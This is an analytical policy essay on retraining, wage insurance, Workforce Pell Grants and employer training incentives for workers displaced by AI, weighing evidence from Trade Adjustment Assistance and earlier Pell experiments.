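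Workers who used the benefits gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages, and they also spent more time employed. In areas with high unemployment, the program made workers more likely to change industries and to move to another local labor market.

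But the yearly gain shrank to zero by the tenth year. Hyman thinks this happened because the new skills became obsolete, and part of his evidence is that the gains faded only in states where training was short. He estimates the program's annual rate of return at between 0 and 9.1 percent, which he considers a lower bound. He leaves open whether his results apply to automation.

A 2012 Mathematica evaluation found a much worse result, a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. It compared people in TAA with similar unemployed workers outside it, so hidden differences between the groups could have distorted the result. It also followed people for only four years, and many finished their training during the Great Recession. Hyman's study deserves more weight because it covered a longer period and its comparison was nearly random.

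TAA's larger failure was that it didn't reach most of the workers it was meant to help. Equitable Growth notes that Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 of them entered training annually. Those who qualified often waited months or years for help. Politics also affected who qualified. Officials approved 81 percent of claims in 1980 but less than 15 percent in each of the next two years, after the Reagan administration took a stricter approach.

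### Do such programs keep people out of work?

Former senator Phil Gramm, a visiting scholar at AEI, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute oppose the whole approach. In *Government Won’t Help the AI Job Transition* (2026), they argue that the US economy grows by moving workers quickly out of declining jobs, and that federal aid slows that movement. They write that TAA did not raise earnings and that people outside the program found jobs faster. They also cite a 1988 study by Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer, which found that each extra week of unemployment benefits kept people out of work for up to one more day. They warn that expanding such programs for AI could leave tens of millions of people idle.

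Their point about speed is weaker for TAA than for unemployment benefits. People who spend a year or two in a course will return to work later, but Hyman found that what they earned afterward more than made up for the delay, which also contradicts the claim that TAA did nothing for earnings. The Katz and Meyer finding is a better reason for caution because it suggests that long income support without training can delay a return to work.

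Wage insurance largely avoids the problem, because it pays only people who have taken a new job. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied TAA's version by comparing workers just above and just below 50, the age when eligibility began. According to Equitable Growth, they found that it made workers 8 to 17 percent more likely to be employed in the two years after losing a job, though this effect later faded to zero. It also raised their total earnings over four years by $18,000 and brought in more revenue than it cost.

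Gramm and Solon would instead build a national AI system to assess unemployed people's aptitudes, train them individually and match them with openings. They would combine it with a work requirement. They say this could be the most effective worker transition in history, but they offer no trial to support that claim.

### Who decides that AI took the job?

To certify a claim under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), an investigator had to find that imports or offshoring had reduced a firm's sales or production. AI has no equivalent of the border records that trade leaves. Suppose an insurer installs an AI claims system in January, stops replacing people who leave, loses a large client in June and lays off 40 claims processors in September. An official could reasonably blame either the software or the lost client. A graduate the insurer never hired would have no job loss to certify, although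 early employment data suggest AI is hurting people at the start of their careers first.

The government could ask employers to report the cause of layoffs themselves. OnLabor's *How Trade Displacement History Can Prepare for AI Displacement Now* describes a New York rule that requires employers to disclose when AI automation causes mass layoffs. But a firm may blame AI for cuts it made for other reasons, or hide AI's role to avoid angering customers. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six recent bills on AI and jobs and questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Hyman's study shows that even in trade cases, similar workers could get different answers from different investigators.

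Equitable Growth suggests "presumptive eligibility" as one way around this. The government would list occupations or industries at high risk from AI, and anyone who lost a job in one of them would qualify automatically. Some people who lost jobs for reasons other than AI would also get help. Equitable Growth accepts this because it thinks TAA's administrators spent too much effort screening out ineligible workers.

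Another option is to help workers regardless of why they lost their jobs. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* rejects "Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders" in favor of stronger unemployment insurance for everyone. This would be fairer, since a cashier and a claims processor who lose their jobs in the same month may need the same help. But it would cost more, and unemployment insurance does not make up for lower pay once someone is back at work. Equitable Growth would raise support for all displaced workers and add targeted help.

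In his 2025 report, Orrell does not say who would certify a job loss or what test they would use. Presuming workers eligible would suit his aim of quick access better than investigating each case. In January 2026, he said on the podcast Scaling Laws that he was working on policy options in case AI causes the displacement many people fear.

A month after Orrell's report, the American Enterprise Institute also published *Reasonable Panic* (2025), which says new AI adjustment programs "aren't called for at the moment" and proposes a national commission to plan for low, medium and high impact. The early history of Trade Adjustment Assistance shows the risk of leaving the details until later. Officials approved none of the program's 26 applications in its first six years.

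### What a claims processor would get

A 55-year-old claims processor might earn $52,000 a year, or $25 an hour, until her employer automates the job, and then find new work at $40,000. Under current programs, she could draw unemployment insurance while she searched, get help at a job center and perhaps receive an Individual Training Account (ITA) of about $2,500. Once she started the new job, nothing would make up for the lower pay.

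Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) wage insurance paid half the difference between a worker's old and new wages for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. It covered workers aged 50 or over whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000 a year. If an eligible worker's pay fell by $12,000 a year, half the difference over two years would be $12,000, so she would receive the $10,000 maximum.

| Over the first two years in the new job | Current help | TAA's old wage insurance |
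|---|---|---|
| Wages | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Wage insurance | $0 | $10,000 |
| Shortfall from her old pay of $104,000 | $24,000 | $14,000 |

A 45-year-old with the same pay cut would get nothing. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a similar benefit for people over a certain age who take lower-paid jobs because of AI, so it would also have an age limit and the problem of proving the cause. Even for the 55-year-old, the help is brief. If her pay stayed $12,000 a year lower until she retired at 67, she would lose $144,000, and the insurance would cover about 7 percent of that loss.

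If she chose to retrain, TAA would have given her far more than an ITA does. According to Hyman, it paid an average of $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year in income support, or $50,000 over two years. At that price, helping the 200,000 people WIOA trains each year would cost about $10 billion, nearly as much as WIOA's current budget.

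## What role does he give colleges, short courses, apprenticeships and employers?

Money for retraining helps a laid-off claims processor only if somebody teaches a course that leads to a job. Colleges and other trainers must choose what to teach months or years before their students look for work, and Orrell thinks they have poor information to go on. In *De-Skilling the Knowledge Economy*, he criticizes official labor statistics because most cover the whole country, which reveals little about local conditions, and most describe the past. He calls them "rearview mirror" data and wants "headlight" data instead, meaning local, timely figures on the skills employers will soon need.

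Orrell, Kent and Owen-Smith (2024) describe a proposed nonprofit institute that would produce such data by combining records from government, schools and businesses. It would also work with state labor agencies on regional reports. Orrell and his coauthors say no forecast will be perfect and promise only "directional guidance."

### A pilot for headlight data

Orrell and Bishop write that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has put $10 million over three years into a pilot. They list AEI, New York University's Coleridge Initiative, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab and the University of Michigan as collaborators. The amount and duration match those of Industries of Ideas, which NSF describes as a project of Michigan, Ohio State and New York University. NSF does not mention AEI or Stanford in its announcement.

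Writing for the project, Cunningham (2026) explains its method in *Why States Need Better Local Labor Market Information for an AI Economy*. Researchers start with university records of people who worked on or trained in federally funded AI research. They use workforce data to find the employers that hire those people, then track how the workforces of these "AI-active" employers change. A state could use the results to learn which college programs supply these employers and what the new hires earn. Arkansas, Ohio and New Jersey are trying out the measures.

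The published results do not yet include any forecasts. NSF's main example comes from Cincinnati, where people in the AI-exposed part of health care and social assistance earned 2.12 times as much as people in the rest of that sector. An organization counts as exposed if it has hired at least one person with an AI research background. That probably includes research hospitals but not home-care agencies, so the pay gap may mostly reflect different kinds of jobs, and colleges cannot use it to decide what to teach.

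The definition of "AI-active" also misses an insurer that buys a claims system from a software company and never hires an AI researcher, even if the insurer lays off half its claims processors.

Orrell himself thinks employers cannot yet say which skills they will need. Drawing on the book *Reshuffle*, he argued on Scaling Laws that competition will force firms to reorganize around AI, and that they won't know what work is left for people until they have done so. Headlight data partly avoid this problem because they record whom firms hire rather than what managers predict. But hiring records can show a new skill only after some firms have begun to pay for it, and the first firms to adopt AI may not resemble those that follow. At best, a college would get some months' warning, which could be enough to change an eight-week course but would come too late for a student halfway through a degree.

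### Pell Grants for short courses

Short courses became eligible for federal Pell Grants, which support low-income students, in July 2026. Until then, the grants covered only programs of at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. Workforce Pell, which Congress created in 2025, extends them to programs of at least 8 but less than 15 weeks, with 150 to 599 hours of instruction. Orrell and Bishop welcome the change as support for flexible, skills-based education. They also welcome a new rule that lets families spend tax-favored 529 education savings on recognized job credentials.

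A program needs two approvals, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions* (2026). The state's governor must first find that it prepares people for high-skill, high-wage or in-demand work and meets employers' hiring needs. The program must also earn credit toward a longer certificate or degree, and its credential must usually be one that more than one employer accepts. The department then checks the program's length and results. At least 70 percent of students must finish within one and a half times the normal time, and at least 70 percent of those who finish must have jobs in the second quarter after leaving.

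The earnings test limits a college's tuition and fees to the amount by which graduates' adjusted median earnings exceed 150 percent of the federal poverty guideline for a single person. That threshold was $22,590 in 2024, so if a course's graduates had adjusted median earnings of $30,000, the college could charge at most $7,410.

These tests should remove the worst courses, but they set a low bar for displaced office workers. Someone who works full time at $11 an hour earns slightly more than the 2024 floor. A course that moved claims processors from $52,000 jobs to $35,000 jobs could pass easily, because the formula ignores what students earned before. The tests also don't compare graduates with similar people who never took the course, so a college could reach 70 percent by admitting people who would have found work anyway.

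Few programs have met even this standard. The department estimated in *What types of programs could be eligible for Workforce Pell Grants?* (2025) that several hundred to a few thousand could qualify. By late November 2026 it had approved three dozen in eight states, according to Kozlowski's *3 Michigan training programs pass first step for new federal grant* (2026). The first were a course for emergency medical technicians in Iowa and one for medical assistants in Indiana, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Michigan approved only 3 of the 42 programs that applied, because the rest did not yet meet the 70 percent standards. EdNC reports that North Carolina's workforce commission approved 43 programs in one vote, about a third of those it considered. These still needed federal approval.

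Some courses fail to qualify for federal money only because of their length. Michigan Public's *Federal money for workforce training begins, but few programs qualify* describes a nursing assistant course at St. Paul College in Minnesota that lasts 112 hours, 38 short of the minimum. The college plans to combine it with a medication aide course so that the longer course can qualify. Students may gain a second skill, but those who wanted only the nursing assistant training will spend longer in class before they can earn.

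### What happened when the government tried this before

The Education Department had already tested the idea in two experiments between 2012 and 2017. One offered Pell Grants to low-income people with a bachelor's degree for job training lasting up to a year. The other offered the grants for very short courses, mostly in fields such as transportation, health care, security and repair. Colleges randomly chose which eligible students got the offer. *The Effects of Expanding Pell Grant Eligibility for Short Occupational Training Programs* (Thomas, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) evaluates both experiments, and *New Research* (DeBaun and Woodhouse, 2024) reports the results.

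| | Degree holders, courses of up to a year | Very short courses, 8 to 15 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled, with the offer | 78% | 66% |
| Enrolled, without it | 52% | 52% |
| Completed a program, with the offer | 52% | 47% |
| Completed a program, without it | 36% | 38% |
| Effect on employment and earnings, about three years after expected completion | None detected | None detected |

The grants helped more people complete courses, but the researchers could not detect any gain in work or pay. The result for degree holders matters most for Orrell's agenda, because many of the office workers he worries about have degrees and Workforce Pell is open to people with a bachelor's degree.

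The evidence is limited because the researchers measured earnings in 2020 and 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting the labor market. The experiments also share a weakness with the national trial of federal training programs. In the experiment with very short courses, the offer led only about nine more people in every hundred to complete a program. Even if each of them earned $4,000 more a year, average earnings in the group would rise by only $360, which could be too little to detect in a study of this size. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the effect of offering grants than of the value of finishing a course.

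AEI's *Don't Write Off Workforce Pell Grants* (2024) gives another reason not to give up on the grants. The pilots had no outcome standards, and the new rules might have excluded their weaker courses. The post also points to FastForward, a Virginia community college program that it credits with raising annual earnings by $4,000 on average. The argument about the new rules is fair for the earnings and placement tests, but the completion test would probably have made less difference. Among students offered grants for very short courses, 66 percent enrolled and 47 percent completed a program, which implies that about 71 percent of those who enrolled finished, already just above the new minimum.

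### Do short courses fit a plan built on adaptability?

Orrell's support for Workforce Pell is hard to reconcile with much of what he says about education. On the podcast, he questioned a new bachelor's degree in AI at the Oregon Institute of Technology because nobody yet knows what jobs an AI-driven economy will have. He recommended "meandering" instead, with students who are good at science also taking humanities, and art history majors taking some math and engineering. He said his history degree had taught him to read, think and write, abilities he had used every day of his career.

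Workforce Pell pays for much narrower training. The department expects typical courses to train nursing aides, phlebotomists, truck drivers and welders. Orrell and Bishop say training programs already overemphasize the occupation-specific skills that such courses teach.

The two positions can reasonably be reconciled. A student loses far less by taking a useless ten-week course than by spending four years on the wrong degree, and a college can revise a short course faster. Many of the jobs these courses are likely to lead to involve manual work or personal care, which Orrell expects to gain value relative to technical office skills. The courses must also count toward a longer certificate or degree, which gives students a way back into education that several college officials told NPR they hope people will use. But the federal tests do not reward colleges for teaching adaptability, and staff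 under pressure to place 70 percent of graduates quickly may well cut whatever does not help with the first job.

For a laid-off claims processor, the larger problem is pay. One student in the St. Paul course was unemployed and hoped for a nursing home job at $20 an hour, which would be a clear improvement for her and her two sons. A claims processor who used to earn $25 an hour would lose about $10,400 a year in the same job, and she might not get a grant at all if her income before the layoff was too high.

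### Community colleges as hosts for better programs

Orrell and Bishop see community colleges as one way to spread sector-based training, the employer-led model with the best trial results. They describe options from the Workforce Futures Initiative, under which Congress and the Labor Department could build such programs into community colleges, offer grants only to organizations that strictly follow the tested models, or expand capacity through established providers such as Per Scholas and Year Up.

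Colleges have a reach that small nonprofits lack. In North Carolina, all 58 community colleges are preparing to take part in Workforce Pell, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce (2026). Employers may teach up to a quarter of a Workforce Pell program under a written agreement with the college.

Funding is the harder problem. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluation of the Pell Grant Experiments Under the Experimental Sites Initiative* reports an average grant of $1,800 in the two experiments, while a well-known sector program can cost $10,000 per student. A college that relied on grants of that size could afford the technical lessons but not the coaching and practical support, and nobody knows whether the model works without that help. Many colleges would also need better records. Some cannot track students after they earn short certificates and have to contact graduates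 one by one to ask whether they found work.

### Who will train the beginners?

Even an excellent course cannot replace the domain expertise people gain on the job. Orrell said on the podcast that firms used to hire beginners for two reasons, to do routine work and to become the experienced staff they would need later. AI removes the first reason. A junior claims processor who copies figures from hundreds of forms gradually learns what an ordinary claim looks like, and later she can spot a suspicious one. If software handles the forms, the insurer saves her salary now but may have nobody to judge the difficult claims in ten years.

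Orrell's main evidence that this has begun is a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 13 percent lag in employment growth for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI. He gives more detail in AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025). The researchers used records from ADP, a payroll company, for 2022 to 2025. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed jobs, which included programming and customer service, grew by 6 to 9 percent in some cases. Pay barely changed, but employment fell where AI automates tasks and grew where it helps people do them.

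Orrell takes these results seriously but lists several reservations, which he credits to *Reason* magazine. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back in 2022, just as AI tools were spreading, so a comparison that starts that year may count some of those cuts as effects of AI. ADP's clients are more often in the Northeast and grow faster than average. The study also leaves out nearly 30 percent of workers because their records contain no job title. He concludes that AI is "probably" disrupting the labor market, which seems right for evidence of this kind. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a later review, likewise warns against attributing the early results to AI alone, and adds that the technology may create occupations that today's data cannot capture.

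If the pattern is real, it could eventually slow growth across the economy. In *Learning by Doing*, a post for AEI, Orrell describes a paper in which the economist Enrique Ide estimates the effect of lost on-the-job learning. Automating 5 percent of entry-level tasks would lower long-run US growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30 percent would lower it by more than 0.3 points. Orrell is wary of projections that run for a century, but the underlying logic does not depend on Ide's numbers. A firm that trains a beginner pays the full cost and may then lose her to a competitor, so each firm would rather hire people whom others have trained. Once AI makes beginners less useful, even fewer firms will choose to train them.

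Orrell therefore wants incentives for individuals and businesses to preserve entry-level jobs. He did not say on the podcast what form the incentives should take or how large they should be.

Apprenticeship is an obvious candidate because apprentices earn a wage while learning from experienced colleagues. Frazier mentioned it in the interview, while Orrell spoke only of incentives in general. Apprentices would learn the unwritten knowledge that classrooms miss, but an employer has to hire them first, and an insurer that no longer wants junior staff has little reason to do so. An apprentice plumber can do useful work early on, but an apprentice in an office where AI already does the simple tasks would produce less while learning, so the employer would probably need a larger subsidy to take her on.

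Workforce Pell could help pay for an apprenticeship's classroom instruction, but not for wages, which are the bigger expense. Sponsors of registered apprenticeships, which the Labor Department or a state agency has approved, may teach up to 49 percent of an eligible program. Employers would also have to redesign the work. For example, an apprentice in claims might check the AI system's routine decisions while an experienced processor reviewed the apprentice's work.

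### Paying employers to train

Orrell and Bishop argue that the tax code discourages firms from investing in people. After the 1986 tax reform, they write, it treated spending on training and on equipment equally. Since then, taxes on investment in plants, machines and software have fallen, while the treatment of training has hardly changed. They describe three ideas under discussion in Congress:

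- a refundable credit for small and medium-sized firms that train workers, which would pay out even if a firm owed no tax
- tax incentives for partnerships between employers and community colleges
- wider deductions for education and training, to include course materials, technology and certifications

They say they want to make the tax code more neutral, so that firms choose the best mix of people and machines, and that they don't want to discourage automation.

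They do not estimate the size of the bias, which is more complicated than their account suggests. A firm can generally deduct the cost of training its staff in the year it pays for the training. It traditionally had to spread the deduction for a machine over several years, so faster write-offs for equipment partly made the two treatments more similar. Payroll tax is a clearer difference, because an employer owes it on a beginner's wages but not on software. A training credit would offset that tax only indirectly.

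Neutral taxes might not save many entry-level jobs either. Suppose a junior processor costs an insurer $50,000 a year, and software can do most of her work for $5,000. A $2,000 training credit would not make it cheaper to keep her. The credit could matter where the worker and the software cost about the same, or where a firm has already decided to keep someone and is deciding whether to retrain them.

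For people who stay in their jobs, Orrell's priority is AI literacy, which he ranks with reading, writing and arithmetic as a basic skill. He wants schools to use AI in every subject and employers to teach it to their current staff. According to a 2024 report he cites from the software company Vention, 25 percent of US workers used AI on the job, compared with 60 percent in China and India. Gallup's more recent US figure is 53 percent, but it includes occasional users.

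Several of his examples come from large companies. The accounting firm PwC has an app that assesses employees at all levels and teaches them through games. Microsoft offers executives an online course on AI strategy, Google offers technical staff one on machine learning, and Accenture trains teams and clients to use AI responsibly. Orrell describes what these programs contain but gives no evidence that they raise pay or protect jobs. Apart from PwC's app, little of this training is obviously meant for a claims processor.

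These companies set up their courses without the proposed credits. The main objection to subsidizing employers is that much of the money would pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. Suppose firms in one state train 1,000 workers a year at $1,000 each, and a 20 percent credit persuades them to train 100 more. The government would pay $200 for each of 1,100 workers, or $220,000, to get $100,000 of additional training.

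Congress could reduce the waste by paying only for training beyond what a firm provided in earlier years, although a firm could then delay courses to lower its baseline. It could also limit the credit to small firms, as one of the proposals does, or to workers in their first year or two in an occupation. Limiting it to beginners would best fit Orrell's concern about entry-level jobs, but it would not help the 55-year-old processor whose employer is deciding whether to retrain her or let her go.
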